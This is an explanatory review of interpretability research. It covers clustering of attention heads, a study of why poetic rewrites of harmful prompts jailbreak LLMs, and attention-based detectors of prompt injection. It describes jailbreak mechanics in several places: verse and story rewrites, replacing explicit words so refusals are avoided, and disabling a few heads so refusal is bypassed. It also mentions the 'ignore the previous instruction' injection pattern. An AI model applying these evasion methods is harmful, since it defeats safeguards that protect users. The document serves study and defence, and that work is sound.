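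In *Revealing the Dark Secrets of BERT*, Kovaleva, Romanov and colleagues (2019) sorted attention maps into five classes that they defined in advance. They saw four patterns, which were vertical stripes (attention to separator tokens), diagonals (attention to neighbouring tokens), mixtures of the two, and blocks (attention within one sentence), and they put everything else in a "heterogeneous" class. They labelled about 400 maps by hand and trained a convolutional network to classify the rest, with an F1 score of 0.86. This is supervised classification, so it could not have discovered a sixth type.

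Kovaleva and colleagues expected the heterogeneous maps to be the most likely to capture linguistic features, but the heads that produce them don't seem to be the most important. *When BERT Plays the Lottery, All Tickets Are Winning* (2020) found almost no correlation (0.015) between a head having heterogeneous maps and consistently surviving pruning (the removal of parts a model can do without).

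In *How Far Does BERT Look At*, Guan, Leng and Li (2020) clustered the 384 attention heads of BERT-large with k-means. They described each head by 21 numbers: its attention to the token itself, to four kinds of separator or punctuation, and to tokens in 16 ranges of distance. K-means places k centres among the points (here, the heads), assigns each point to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the mean of its points, and repeats the last two steps until nothing changes. With k = 4, the clusters resembled the types that earlier work had defined by hand.

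They also tested whether the groups affected the model's performance. Removing the diagonal heads, about 26% of the total, cut accuracy on a question-answering test from 82.9% to 4.6%. Removing the "dense" heads, which spread their attention widely and were about as numerous, cut it only to 79.9%. This is better evidence than a plot because it shows that the groups differ in their effect on accuracy, not just in how their maps look.

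More recent work raises a problem with the distances themselves. Over half of the attention in layers 6–10 of the BERT model that Clark and colleagues studied goes to a separator token, which acts as an attention sink. Papamichalis and Ruane (2026), in *Which Question Is Your Attention Metric Answering?*, give an example with three heads, where the first weight in each row is the sink:

$$p=(0.90,\,0.08,\,0.02),\quad q=(0.70,\,0.24,\,0.06),\quad r=(0.90,\,0.02,\,0.08)$$

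The distance from p is 0.26 for q and 0.08 for r, so p and r look alike. But if we drop the sink and rescale the remaining weights to sum to 1, p and q both become (0.8, 0.2) and r becomes (0.2, 0.8), so p is identical to q and 0.85 away from r. Papers rarely report whether they drop the sink and rescale, but across ten pretrained models this choice changed which of two heads was closer to a third in 17–47% of comparisons. Papamichalis and Ruane also re-ran a standard procedure for clustering BERT's heads and concluded that the most prominent structure it found was an artefact of this choice.

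The hand-made types have a similar weakness. *Effective Attention Sheds Light On Interpretability* (2021) replaced the raw weights with "effective" attention, which leaves out the part of the weights that can't affect a head's output. The share of vertical patterns fell and the share of blocks and diagonals rose.

Researchers have since clustered heads in other kinds of model. In *Induction Meets Biology*, Pomerants, Nikankin and colleagues (2026) ran k-means on 149 heads that a protein model uses to recognise repeated sequences. The clusters contained 99 heads that attend at fixed distances, 43 that favour particular amino acids, and seven that match a position to its counterpart in the other copy of the repeat. The researchers had already spotted these three patterns by eye and designed several of their features to measure them, so the clustering only partly confirms the patterns independently.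 *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) found two large clusters in an image-and-text model, one of heads that matter for nearly every image and one of heads that matter only for some.

### Groups of prompts

Clusters of prompts bear more directly on safety, but they can easily reflect a simple property of the text, such as its length. Bouger, Teglia and Loubet Moundi (2026), in *Influence Score and Transformers interpretability*, studied a classifier that labels prompts as injections or benign. They estimated how strongly each attention head contributes to either label, summed these scores for each prompt, and ran k-means on the totals for benign prompts that the classifier got right. The score uses the heads' outputs, not their attention maps. They interpreted the three clusters as several internal routes to the verdict "benign".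 But the median prompt lengths in the clusters were 2,103, 313 and 115 characters. A single mechanism that responds differently to long documents and one-line translation tasks might produce the same three groups.

In *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models*, Katzy, Popescu and colleagues (2026) studied StarCoder2, a family of open code-writing models, as the models filled gaps in Java files. Every input had exactly 256 tokens, so differences in length could not explain the clusters. A neural network compressed each attention map into 512 numbers. For each head separately, they reduced the 512 numbers to eight and ran HDBSCAN, an algorithm that finds dense regions and determines the number of clusters from the data.

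Katzy and colleagues clustered the attention maps without using the correct answers. They then trained a supervised classifier to predict whether the model had filled the gap correctly, based on which cluster each head's map fell into. Half of the inputs had correct completions, so guessing would score about 50%. The classifier reached 55–60% on several tasks, including variable names and text strings, and just over 70% on line endings. The clusters therefore contained some information about the outcome, but extracting it required labels and the cluster assignments of between 720 and 1,920 heads.

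### Why a real signal can produce no cluster

Clustering can miss an outcome that a probe can predict. Suppose, for example, that prompts differ in format (verse or prose) and in outcome (safe or unsafe answer), and all four combinations are equally common. Each prompt has two independent features, both with a variance of 1 among prompts with the same format and outcome. On average, the format feature is 3.9 standard deviations higher for verse than for prose, and the outcome feature is 0.8 standard deviations higher for unsafe answers than for safe ones.

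If both features follow a normal distribution within each class, a gap of d standard deviations gives an AUROC of $\Phi(d/\sqrt{2})$, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. That makes 0.997 for format and 0.71 for outcome, close to what Sorokoletova and colleagues measured with their probes. For balanced classes, the total variance of a feature is $1+d^2/4$:

$$\text{format: }1+\frac{3.9^2}{4}=4.80,\qquad \text{outcome: }1+\frac{0.8^2}{4}=1.16$$

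The features are uncorrelated, so each principal axis is one of the features. The first axis accounts for 4.80 of the total variance of 5.96, or about 81%. Safe and unsafe prompts overlap completely along this axis.

K-means with two clusters also groups the prompts by format, because a split halfway along the format feature reduces the within-cluster variance from 5.96 to 2.08, while a split along the outcome feature reduces it only to 5.22. The clusters match the format of 97% of the prompts. A probe that uses the outcome feature can still classify 66% of the outcomes correctly, so the absence of clusters by safety outcome is not evidence that the vectors lack information about safety. To test whether they contain it, a researcher has to train a probe on the outcome labels.

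### Checking a cluster claim

A claim that clusters correspond to a label needs a measure of agreement. The usual one is the adjusted Rand index, which looks at all pairs of items and asks whether two groupings both put the pair together or both keep it apart. If RI is the share of pairs on which they agree and E is the share expected by chance, then

$$\text{ARI}=\frac{\text{RI}-E}{1-E}$$

Identical groupings score 1 and unrelated ones score about 0. In the example, the two clusters score 0.90 against format and 0 against outcome. Even the best possible split on the outcome feature would score only 0.10 against outcome, so a usable signal can still have a low index. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in LLMs through Subconcept Probing* (2025) clustered the learned weights of probes for different kinds of harm and used the index to compare the clusters with the dataset's broader harm categories.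 The highest index in any layer was 0.072. This is evidence against a match with those categories, but it doesn't mean that the probes fail.

The silhouette score needs no labels. For each item, a is the mean distance to the other members of its cluster and b is the mean distance to the members of the nearest other cluster:

$$s=\frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}$$

In the Ward example, the head at 30% has a = 18 and b = 45, so s = 0.6. The average over all five heads is 0.78 with two clusters and 0.62 with three (a head alone in its cluster counts as 0), which again favours two. A high score shows that the groups are compact and well separated, but clusters that follow prompt length can score as well as clusters that follow refusal.

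Resampling tests whether attention heads stay in the same groups when the data changes. Guan and colleagues refitted their clusters ten times on random halves of the data, and 94–96% of heads stayed in the same group. Three and five clusters were also stable, so stability alone did not determine the number. They chose four because a t-SNE plot showed four groups and people could interpret them.

To compare two clustering trees, a researcher can record the height at which each pair of items first joins in each tree, then correlate the two sets of heights. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) uses this measure, called cophenetic correlation, to compare trees from different models and tasks. The same measure could compare trees built from attention vectors for verse and for prose, or for short and long prompts.

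Scaling and the number of clusters both need varying too. Expressing one feature in percentages and the others as fractions multiplies its variance by 10,000, and it will then dominate any distance. Dividing every feature by its standard deviation removes this problem, but in the two-feature example k-means would still split the prompts by format, because the format feature's two humps are so far apart. Asking for four clusters instead of two would help more. K-means would then tend to divide each format along the outcome feature, and the new groups would match the outcome for about 66% of prompts. But if the data also had a third, normally distributed feature that was unrelated to both labels and had a variance of 1.2, k-means would divide the formats along that feature instead.

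## Do attention patterns show why poetic requests get past refusals?

Many language models refuse a harmful request in prose but answer it when it is written as a poem. Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models*, tested this on 25 models current in late 2025. They took 1,200 harmful prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, and had a language model, DeepSeek-R1, rewrite each one as verse. Across the 25 models, the share of unsafe answers rose from 8.08% for the prose to 43.07% for the poems. Bisconti and colleagues did not identify the cause, and DW's news article *AI language models duped by poems* (2025) described the cause as not entirely clear.

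Poetic requests may get past refusals because verse changes what the model attends to. In *From Adversarial Poetry to Adversarial Tales*, Bisconti, Galisai and colleagues (2026) hid requests in cyberpunk stories and got unsafe answers even more often (71.3% across 26 models). They proposed recording a model's attention on literary and plain versions of the same requests to see whether the patterns differ. Sorokoletova and colleagues, from the same group, then did this for poems with Qwen3-14B. They wanted to know whether the poems work because of a particular poetic device, because the model fails to recognise verse, or because verse changes how the model processes the whole prompt.

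### The prompts and the answers

The main dataset has 1,197 prose prompts from the AILuminate benchmark and 1,200 poems that DeepSeek-R1 made from the same benchmark. The model was told to write poems that would disguise the request and still draw out the harmful answer. Because the poems were written as attacks rather than neutral translations, the verse form can't fully explain their success. Bisconti and colleagues also caution that one rewriting model with one set of instructions represents only one version of poetic style, and that poems by people might give different results.

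Qwen3-14B answered every prompt with its "thinking" mode switched off, so it wrote out no reasoning first. It always output the most probable next token, which makes the answers reproducible. The three judge models (GPT-OSS-120B, Kimi-K2-Thinking and DeepSeek-R1) rated its answers unsafe for 10.44% of the prose prompts and 46.92% of the poems.

The "safe" label here covers more than refusals. In the earlier poetry study, which used the same three judges, a vague reply that gave away nothing harmful also counted as safe. The safe class therefore probably mixes at least two kinds of behaviour, which makes it harder for a probe to learn. Wrong labels would also lower a probe's score, but not enough to explain a very weak result. For example, if the classes were balanced and one label in ten was wrong at random, a true AUROC of 0.775 would fall to 0.72.

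Sorokoletova and colleagues calibrated their method on a separate set of 20 hand-labelled prose–poem pairs. Qwen3-14B gave unsafe answers to seven of the poems and six of the prose prompts, so the verse made almost no difference.

### Removing poetic devices

Before turning to attention, Sorokoletova and colleagues tested which properties of a poem the jailbreak depends on. They listed poetic devices based on the work of the literary theorist Yury Lotman, covering sound, word choice, syntax, rhyme, metre, stanza form and imagery. They removed devices from poems that had received unsafe answers and added them to prose that had received safe ones. They tested single devices, such as alliteration, then groups and combinations. Each test used 30 prose–poem pairs, and they counted a device as a cause only if changing it consistently changed the safety label.

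No single device met this standard. On average, changing a device flipped the label in about 16% of cases in either direction. Removing rhyme turned 5 of 30 unsafe answers into safe ones, and adding rhyme turned 7 of 30 safe answers into unsafe ones. The 95% confidence interval for 5 out of 30 is about 7% to 34%. The tests are large enough to rule out a device that works nearly every time, but too small to rank the devices.

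The seven prose prompts that became jailbreaks point to a different cause. To make them rhyme, the researchers had to replace explicit words with rhyming synonyms, and they attribute the unsafe answers to the missing words, not the rhyme. They then tested vocabulary directly. In one test, they moved the explicit harmful terms from the prose into the poems. In the other, they substituted fairly neutral terms. Only the first change had a causal effect on safety.

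They conclude that literary jailbreaks work by accumulating stylistic irregularities and avoiding words that the model has learned to refuse. Their main example of accumulation is a poem about a cyberattack. The model still gave a harmful answer after they cut the poem down to a short metaphor, and it only gave a safe answer once they had removed nearly all the stylistic devices.

The evidence for word choice is better than the evidence for an accumulation of poetic devices. Removing a poem's devices one by one also brings its wording closer to the plain original request, so the stripping test can't separate the effects of accumulation and word choice. The first vocabulary test changed the words but kept the poetic form, and the safety labels shifted with the wording.

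### Roles, layers and phases

For the attention analysis, Sorokoletova and colleagues used their 72 pooled features, which combine six token roles, four layer groups and three phases of the answer. They drew on the device tests to choose the roles. The figurative role covers every word in a non-literal passage, and the harmful-request role covers any command to produce something harmful, whether literal or metaphorical. The scene-setting role covers any text in neither of these. Technical terms have their own role because changing them sometimes changed how the model interpreted a request. Function words have their own role because they consistently drew a lot of attention. The punctuation role includes line breaks, which are far more common in poems than in prose.

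The researchers adjusted the language models' role labelling until it fully agreed with human annotators on the 20 calibration pairs. Because they used those pairs for tuning, the agreement is not an estimate of accuracy on the other 2,397 prompts.

The layer groups (0, 1–4, 5–6 and 7–39) were the same for poems and prose, and Sorokoletova and colleagues infer that they reflect the model's architecture, not the input. With this grouping, 54 of the 72 features describe the first seven layers, and only 18 describe the other 33.

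### Poems bunch together, unsafe answers don't

Sorokoletova and colleagues first plotted the vectors on their first three principal components, which capture 79.4% of the variance. The poems form a compact cluster, while the prose prompts spread over a much larger region that partly overlaps with it. Prompts that got safe answers overlap heavily with those that got unsafe answers on all three components.

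According to the paper's abstract, the researchers cluster the attention vectors, and this clustering separates the formats clearly but not the safety labels. In the body of the paper, however, they cluster only the layers. The evidence about prompts is the projection, which does not assign any prompt to a group.

They also infer from the plot that safe and unsafe prompts are "linearly inseparable" within each format. A plot of three axes can't establish that, because the other 69 axes contain 20.6% of the variance, and safe and unsafe prompts could differ along those. The probes do separate the two classes somewhat better than chance.

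The poems' features could cluster tightly even without any special processing of verse. One model wrote all the poems, following a few examples, so they are likely to be more alike than the benchmark prompts are. They are also much longer than the prose, so their attention weights are smaller and the features have less room to vary.

### What the probes predicted

The main probes are logistic regressions with an L1 penalty, which charges the probe for the size of its weights. With labels $y_i$ of +1 or −1 and feature vectors $x_i$, training minimises

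$$\sum_{j}|w_j|+C\sum_{i}\log\left(1+e^{-y_i(w\cdot x_i+b)}\right)$$

The second sum measures how badly the probe fits the labels, and C sets how much this matters compared with keeping the weights small. The penalty pushes many weights to exactly zero, so the probe uses only some of the features. For each training set, the researchers chose C by cross-validation, testing different values on held-out parts of the training data.

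They trained one probe to tell verse from prose on all prompts, and two to tell safe from unsafe answers, one for verse prompts and one for prose prompts. For comparison, they trained two classifiers that can use combinations of features: a support vector machine with a Gaussian kernel, which can draw curved boundaries, and a neural network with one hidden layer. Each pair of numbers in the table gives accuracy, then AUROC. For the neural network, the table gives only accuracy.

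| Probe | Logistic regression | Support vector machine | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verse or prose, all prompts | 0.985, 0.997 | 0.993, 1.000 | 0.993 |
| Safe or unsafe, prose only | 0.673, 0.709 | 0.601, 0.652 | 0.638 |
| Safe or unsafe, poems only | 0.658, 0.722 | 0.654, 0.717 | 0.671 |

The format probe needed only 39 of the 72 features to distinguish poems from prose. Its success is evidence against the idea that poems get past refusals because the model's attention patterns are the same for both. But it doesn't show that the model uses the difference, which may reflect little more than prompt length and the annotators' role labels.

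The safety probes have different baselines. For prose, the researchers balanced the classes at 122 prompts each, so guessing gives 50% accuracy, and the probe does 17 percentage points better. For poems, always predicting a safe answer gives 53%, and the probe does 13 points better. The prose result is less certain because its test folds contained only about 49 prompts each and accuracy varied more between folds, with a standard deviation of 0.087, compared with 0.035 for the poems.

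The more flexible classifiers were no better at predicting safety overall. Sorokoletova and colleagues think this confirms that the safety signal in the features is linear. That is reasonable for the 1,200 poems, but the balanced prose set has only 244 prompts, probably too few for a flexible classifier to find a complicated pattern even if there is one.

### Why the formats need separate safety probes

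A classifier that only distinguishes poems from prose would reach an AUROC of about 0.72 on the combined prompts. It would give every poem a score of 1 and every prose prompt a score of 0, where a higher score means "more likely to get an unsafe answer". Poems make up 563 of the 688 prompts with unsafe answers, and prose makes up 1,072 of the 1,709 with safe answers.

To get the AUROC, pick one prompt of each kind at random. The classifier ranks them correctly if the unsafe one is a poem and the safe one is prose, which has probability

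$$\frac{563}{688}\times\frac{1072}{1709}=0.513$$

If both have the same format, the scores tie, and a tie counts as half. The probability of a tie is

$$\frac{563}{688}\times\frac{637}{1709}+\frac{125}{688}\times\frac{1072}{1709}=0.419$$

The AUROC is therefore 0.513 + 0.419/2 = 0.72. This rule uses no information about why one poem gets an unsafe answer and another doesn't, yet its accuracy of 68.2% is slightly higher than that of the two safety probes. Always predicting a safe answer would be even more accurate on the combined set, at 71.3%.

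A pooled probe could do even better by combining the format with the weak signals inside each format. If the scores for safe and unsafe answers within each format are normally distributed with equal variance, signals as strong as those Sorokoletova and colleagues measured would give a pooled AUROC of about 0.82. A reader who saw only this number might conclude that attention predicts jailbreaks fairly well, but the 0.82 would contain no more information about individual poems than the 0.72 does.

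Separate probes remove the effect of format but not of topic. In the study of 25 models, the poems got unsafe answers 52.8% of the time for privacy and 36.5% for sexual content, with the other ten hazard categories in between. A classifier given only the category would have an AUROC of about 0.56 on these averages. The AUROC could be higher for a single model, because averaging over models evens out differences between topics. Some of the 0.72 may therefore come from the poems' topics.

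### Which features carried the signal

Early in the answer, attention to figurative language in layers 5–6 predicted verse, while attention to scene-setting in those layers predicted prose. Punctuation had the largest coefficients, followed by function words, and both predicted prose. The strongest patterns came from layers 1–6 in the first third of the 50 tokens, so Sorokoletova and colleagues infer that the model determines the format early.

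These coefficients come from a second logistic regression, not the probe with 0.985 accuracy. Sorokoletova and colleagues trained it for the plot with a different penalty, and on the raw features instead of features rescaled to the same variance. They describe the coefficients as directly comparable because all of them are on the original attention scale. But each coefficient is the effect of one unit of attention on the probe's score, and some features vary far more than others. A feature with a coefficient of 5 that varies by 0.10 moves the score by 0.5, while a feature with a coefficient of 20 that varies by only 0.01 moves it by 0.2. Rescaling the features could therefore change their ranking in the plot.

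The coefficients for safety were much smaller, and attention to the harmful request mattered most in both formats. Function words came second in prose and scene-setting came second in poems, and the coefficients for both had opposite signs in the two formats. Attention to figurative and technical words was associated with a safe answer in poems but an unsafe one in prose. If these sign changes are real, a safety probe trained on prose would weight some roles in the wrong direction on poems, which would be a problem for a general jailbreak monitor. But the signal is weak, so some of the changes may be noise.

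The early phase, which covers the first 17 tokens of the answer, was again the most informative. Refusals often open with a stock phrase, so in many cases the model had probably already begun to refuse or comply within those tokens. The safety probes therefore don't give early warning, and a classifier that read the 17 tokens themselves might do better.

Sorokoletova and colleagues also compared which features had non-zero coefficients in the format and safety probes, and concluded that format and safety correspond to largely separate attention patterns. This comparison is weak evidence because the probes use an L1 penalty. When two features carry nearly the same information, the penalty tends to keep one and drop the other, and small differences in the data can decide which. Two probes can therefore rely on the same underlying pattern through different features.

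### Is safety computed outside attention?

Sorokoletova and colleagues infer from the weak safety probes that the computation behind safe behaviour "is not concentrated in attention". They suggest that it likely involves later components, such as the small networks that process each token separately. The probes can't establish even these cautiously worded claims, because the 72 numbers leave out most of what attention does.

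Much of the loss comes from keeping only the strongest head. Suppose that in some layer, one head always gives the word "poison" a weight of 0.6. A second head, which helps trigger refusals, gives the word 0.4 when the model refuses and 0.05 when a jailbreak succeeds. The maximum is 0.6 in both cases, so the features don't change. Without the first head, the maximum would fall from 0.4 to 0.05, but averaging over the 33 layers of the last group would shrink the difference to 0.35/33, or about 0.01.

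The features also cover only attention from the answer to the prompt. They leave out attention between the prompt's tokens, which is how the model gathers information about the request before it starts to answer.

Research on individual heads suggests the opposite. *On the Role of Attention Heads in Large Language Model Safety* (2024) introduced a method for disabling one head at a time and scoring its importance for safety. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads* (2025), which Sorokoletova and colleagues cite, found that safety behaviour relies too heavily on a few heads and proposed a training method that spreads it over more of them. If a few heads matter, a summary that discards which head is which is poorly suited to finding them.

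Yin, Han and Li (2026) give the most detailed account in *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks*. They studied Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, starting with the refusal direction, which is the average difference between a middle layer's hidden states for harmful and harmless instructions. They traced this direction back through the attention heads' weight matrices to measure how much each head's output pushes the model towards refusal. Then they compared harmful requests that the model refused with successful jailbreak versions of the same requests. Out of about 10,000 attack attempts, only 378 for Llama-2 and 176 for Llama-3 produced such a pair.

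Some attention heads, mostly in early layers, pushed towards refusal on the plain requests but much less on the jailbreaks. Others, in the middle layers, pushed at least as strongly on the jailbreaks as on the plain requests. Intervening on just eight heads of the first type made the model answer over 95% of the requests it normally refused, up from 0%. Yin and colleagues caution that suppressing these heads is enough to bypass refusal, but that real attacks may also bypass it in other ways.

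At least for the Llama models, this is hard to reconcile with a general claim that safety lies mostly outside attention, but it doesn't contradict the weak probe results. Yin and colleagues measured the heads' outputs, which can change while the attention maps stay the same, and their attacks did not include poems. The refusal directions they used also came from middle layers (12 and 14 of 32), which would be roughly layers 15 to 18 in a 40-layer model such as Qwen3-14B. Sorokoletova and colleagues averaged those layers together as part of a large group.

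If safety information is mainly in hidden states, probes on hidden states should predict jailbreaks much better than probes on attention, and they appear to. *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?* (Kirch, Weisser and colleagues, 2024) applied 35 attack methods to 300 harmful prompts and predicted success from the hidden state of the last prompt token. Accuracy on balanced data was over 80% for three models and at least 70% for two others, compared with 66–67% for the attention probes.

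But success rates in that study differed greatly between attack methods. For the Mistral model, the median method succeeded 26% of the time and the best over 90%. Every method appeared in both the training and the test data, so a probe could gain accuracy by recognising the method, just as a pooled safety probe could by recognising verse. When Kirch and colleagues tested probes on methods left out of training, accuracy was often below chance and the mean was typically under 70%, with the Mistral model an exception.

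A fair comparison would train both kinds of probe on the same poems, labels and model. The hidden-state probe would need more than the final token or an average over the sequence, because *Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal* (2026) found that neither was enough to detect jailbreaks robustly. If the same is true of attention, a better summary would record which layer and token each signal came from.

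### One model and one summary

Sorokoletova and colleagues acknowledge that their pooling loses information, and they suggest looking for heads that specialise in literary jailbreaks. They haven't tested how much the results depend on the choice of six roles. They also point out that a full explanation would require tracing the heads' outputs through the rest of the model.

All the results come from Qwen3-14B, which they chose because it was the largest open model their hardware could handle. They expect other models to share the mechanism because poems jailbreak many different models, and they cite a hypothesis that neural networks converge on similar weight patterns whatever they are trained on. Bisconti and colleagues had already argued, in work on stories, that models would inherit the same weaknesses if the hypothesis is right.

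The behaviour of the 25 models gives this only limited support. Rewriting the prompts as poems raised unsafe answers by 62 percentage points for DeepSeek's models but by three for Anthropic's, and one model, Claude Haiku 4.5, gave slightly fewer unsafe answers to poems than to prose. The effect also varies within the Qwen3 family. On the same benchmark, Qwen3-32B's rate rose from 9.7% to 69.1% with the poems, while Qwen3-14B's reached only 46.9%. Something that differs between models, perhaps their safety training, must account for much of the effect, and attention maps from a single model can't show what it is.

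Sorokoletova and colleagues suggest looking next for a direction in the hidden states that corresponds to a "poetic processing mode", then weakening it while the model reads a poem. If the model then refused more often, we would have much stronger evidence than any of the probes provide that the way it processes verse causes the jailbreak.

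## Can attention detect prompt injections and jailbreaks?

The 72 features from the poetry study merge all the attention heads in a layer. Most attention-based detectors of prompt injection keep the heads separate and look for those that react to an attack. This approach goes back to *Attention Tracker* (Hung, Ko and colleagues, 2024), which compared Llama-3-8B's attention maps for ordinary prompts and prompts with an injected instruction. When there was an injection, some heads gave much less attention to the user's instruction and more to the injected text at the last token of the prompt, just before the model starts to answer. The paper calls this the distraction effect.

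The effect was larger for types of attack that succeeded more often. Because this compares types of attack, it doesn't show that attention to the instruction is lower on the particular prompts where an attack succeeds.

### How Attention Tracker selects its heads

Hung and colleagues found the heads that show the effect by comparing 30 normal sentences written by GPT-4 to 30 containing an order to ignore the previous instruction. The user's instruction was just to say a word. In Llama-3-8B, only about 0.3% of heads passed the selection rule, or roughly three out of 1,024. Gupta and Tembey later repeated the comparison on newer models.

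The detector flags an attack if the average focus score of these heads (the share of attention that goes to the instruction rather than the data) is below a threshold. On deepset, a public collection of short injections and harmless prompts, the AUROC was 0.821 with all of Llama-3-8B's heads and 0.986 with only the selected ones. An even stricter selection rule left about one head and lowered the AUROC to 0.869.

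Across five models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, Hung and colleagues' method reached an AUROC of 0.97–0.99 on deepset and 0.99–1.00 on Open-Prompt-Injection, a benchmark of tasks such as spam detection and grammar correction. Prompt-Guard, a text classifier from Meta, reached 0.75 and 0.97. Hung and colleagues described their method as training-free and concluded that the attention heads selected on artificial sentences transfer to other datasets and attacks.

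The deepset result is weaker evidence of transfer than it seems. The dataset has no user instructions, so "Say xxxxxx" was put before every prompt, which is almost the same instruction used to select the heads. With other instructions, tested on a small Qwen2 model, the AUROC ranged from 0.893 to 0.979. It was 0.967 for the meaningless string "asfdsasd" and 0.965 for "today is tuesday". Neither gives the model a task, so a low focus score need not mean that the model has switched from one task to another. Text that looks like a command may attract attention whatever comes before it.

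### Long documents lower the focus score

In *PIShield*, Zou, Liu and colleagues (2025) at Pennsylvania State University and Duke University tested Attention Tracker as a baseline for their own detector. On four benchmarks with short texts, Attention Tracker raised no false alarms but missed 53–100% of the attacks. On two benchmarks with long documents, it caught every attack but also flagged 98–99% of the clean documents. At the threshold they used, Attention Tracker was mostly separating long texts from short ones.

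A simple example shows how this can happen. Suppose a head gives each token of a 20-token instruction ten times as much attention as an ordinary data token. An injection of 10 tokens gets twenty times as much per token. If an ordinary data token counts as 1 unit of attention, the instruction gets 200 units and the injection another 200. The focus scores are then:

| Document | Clean | With injection |
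|---|---|---|
| 100 tokens | 200/300 = 0.67 | 200/500 = 0.40 |
| 2,000 tokens | 200/2,200 = 0.09 | 200/2,400 = 0.08 |

A threshold of 0.5 separates the two short documents but flags both long ones. Lowering the threshold doesn't help much, because the gap between the long documents is only 0.01 and ordinary variation between prompts could easily hide it.

Hung and colleagues found that attention to the instruction fell as the data grew longer. They considered the fall negligible compared with the increase in length, but for a detector, the relevant comparison is with the gap in attention between clean and attacked prompts.

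Kawasaki and Lee tested the transfer claim on AI agents, which call tools and read the results. Kawasaki works for HiddenLayer, an AI security company that sponsored the research, and Lee is at Oregon State University. Their hardest test was AgentDojo, a benchmark that hides injections in tool outputs such as bank records. They used its banking and Slack tasks, treating the user's task as the instruction and the tool output as the data.

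Attention Tracker, using heads selected on artificial sentences, had an average AUROC over five models of 0.97 on deepset but 0.57 on AgentDojo. On AgentDojo, Gemma 2 scored 0.83, while the other four models scored between 0.39 and 0.59. Kawasaki and Lee plotted focus score against prompt length for Llama-3-8B. The AgentDojo prompts were much longer than the deepset ones, and the scores of clean and attacked AgentDojo prompts largely overlapped. Tool outputs also differ from deepset prompts in structure, so the plot can't show how much of the failure is due to length alone.

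### Using all the heads

Kawasaki and Lee replaced the average with a linear discriminant, which gives every head its own weight. They call this version AttnDA. If f is the vector of focus scores for all heads, the detector computes $w\cdot f$ with

$$w=\big((1-\varepsilon)S+\varepsilon I\big)^{-1}(m_{\text{attack}}-m_{\text{clean}})$$

Here $m_{\text{attack}}$ and $m_{\text{clean}}$ are the mean vectors of the two classes, and S is a diagonal matrix of each head's variance, summed over the two classes. The small constant ε prevents heads with tiny variances from getting very large weights. A head's weight is positive if its focus on the instruction rises during an attack.

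They trained both detectors on the artificial sentences and, separately, on examples from each test dataset. The table gives AUROCs averaged over the five models. InjecAgent is a benchmark of agents that use tools, and LLMail-Inject comes from a competition to attack an email assistant.

| Test data | Attention Tracker, artificial training data | AttnDA, artificial training data | Attention Tracker, same dataset | AttnDA, same dataset |
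|---|---|---|---|---|
| deepset | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.92 |
| LLMail-Inject | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| InjecAgent | 0.72 | 0.83 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| AgentDojo | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.94 |

The largest difference is on AgentDojo, where training on the right kind of data helps AttnDA a lot and Attention Tracker hardly at all. This may be because Attention Tracker's selection rule excludes all heads whose focus on the instruction rises during attacks. For Qwen2-1.5B trained on AgentDojo, 41.7% of heads had positive learned weights, meaning their focus rose. On deepset and LLMail-Inject, nearly all weights were negative, as Attention Tracker assumes.

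AttnDA's weights don't transfer well to AgentDojo either. When Kawasaki and Lee trained it on one of the other three datasets, its AUROC on AgentDojo was 0.62–0.65. They also compared weight vectors by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors in the same direction and 0 for vectors at right angles. For Qwen2-1.5B, weights trained on AgentDojo had a similarity of 0.06–0.17 to weights trained on other data, compared with 0.80 between weights trained on two random resamples of AgentDojo. Across all 12 combinations of different training and test datasets, the average AUROC was 0.79 for AttnDA and 0.75 for Attention Tracker.

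### Why ignoring correlations helped

The diagonal matrix S ignores correlations between heads. A full covariance matrix includes them, and in principle that allows a better classifier. Kawasaki and Lee tested this with one model, Qwen2-1.5B, trained on AgentDojo:

| Covariance matrix | AgentDojo | deepset | LLMail-Inject | InjecAgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.41 |
| Within layers only | 0.98 | 0.57 | 0.31 | 0.26 |
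| Diagonal (AttnDA) | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.84 |

The two versions with correlations did better on AgentDojo and mostly much worse elsewhere. To see how correlations can do this, take two heads with a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.9. Suppose their scores rise by 1.0 and 0.8 during an attack. With the diagonal matrix (and ε = 0), the weights are 1.0 and 0.8. With the full matrix they are

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0.9\\0.9&1\end{pmatrix}^{-1}\begin{pmatrix}1.0\\0.8\end{pmatrix}\approx\begin{pmatrix}1.47\\-0.53\end{pmatrix}$$

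The second head's score rises during attacks, but its weight is now negative because the classifier uses that score to cancel variation that the two heads share. On new data where attacks raise the scores by 0.5 and 1.5 instead, the full version's output falls by 0.05 and the diagonal version's rises by 1.7. The full version would then rank attacks slightly below clean prompts, which gives an AUROC under 0.5.

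A full covariance matrix for the model's 336 heads also requires estimating 56,280 covariances, and Kawasaki and Lee had only 51 AgentDojo cases to divide between training and testing because they ran out of GPU memory for more. AttnDA's score of 0.94 on AgentDojo has a 95% interval of 0.84 to 1.00, which excludes Attention Tracker's 0.62 but doesn't account for the small training set.

The other agent datasets have problems too. InjecAgent supplied 992 attacks but only 16 clean examples. LLMail-Inject had no clean emails, so Kawasaki and Lee had GPT-4o-mini delete the injection from each attack email. This controls for the surrounding text, but the clean version will usually be shorter, and length alone can change the focus score.

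### Attention maps or hidden states?

PIShield is a linear probe on the last token's hidden state. It reads the data without the user's instruction and predicts whether the data contains an instruction. Zou and colleagues trained it on 10,000 clean and 10,000 contaminated texts, some as long as 10,000 words, and used the layer that did best on validation data. On the benchmarks where Attention Tracker had performed poorly, it flagged 0.5% of clean texts and missed 1.4% of attacks on average. It can raise false alarms when a document contains a legitimate instruction.

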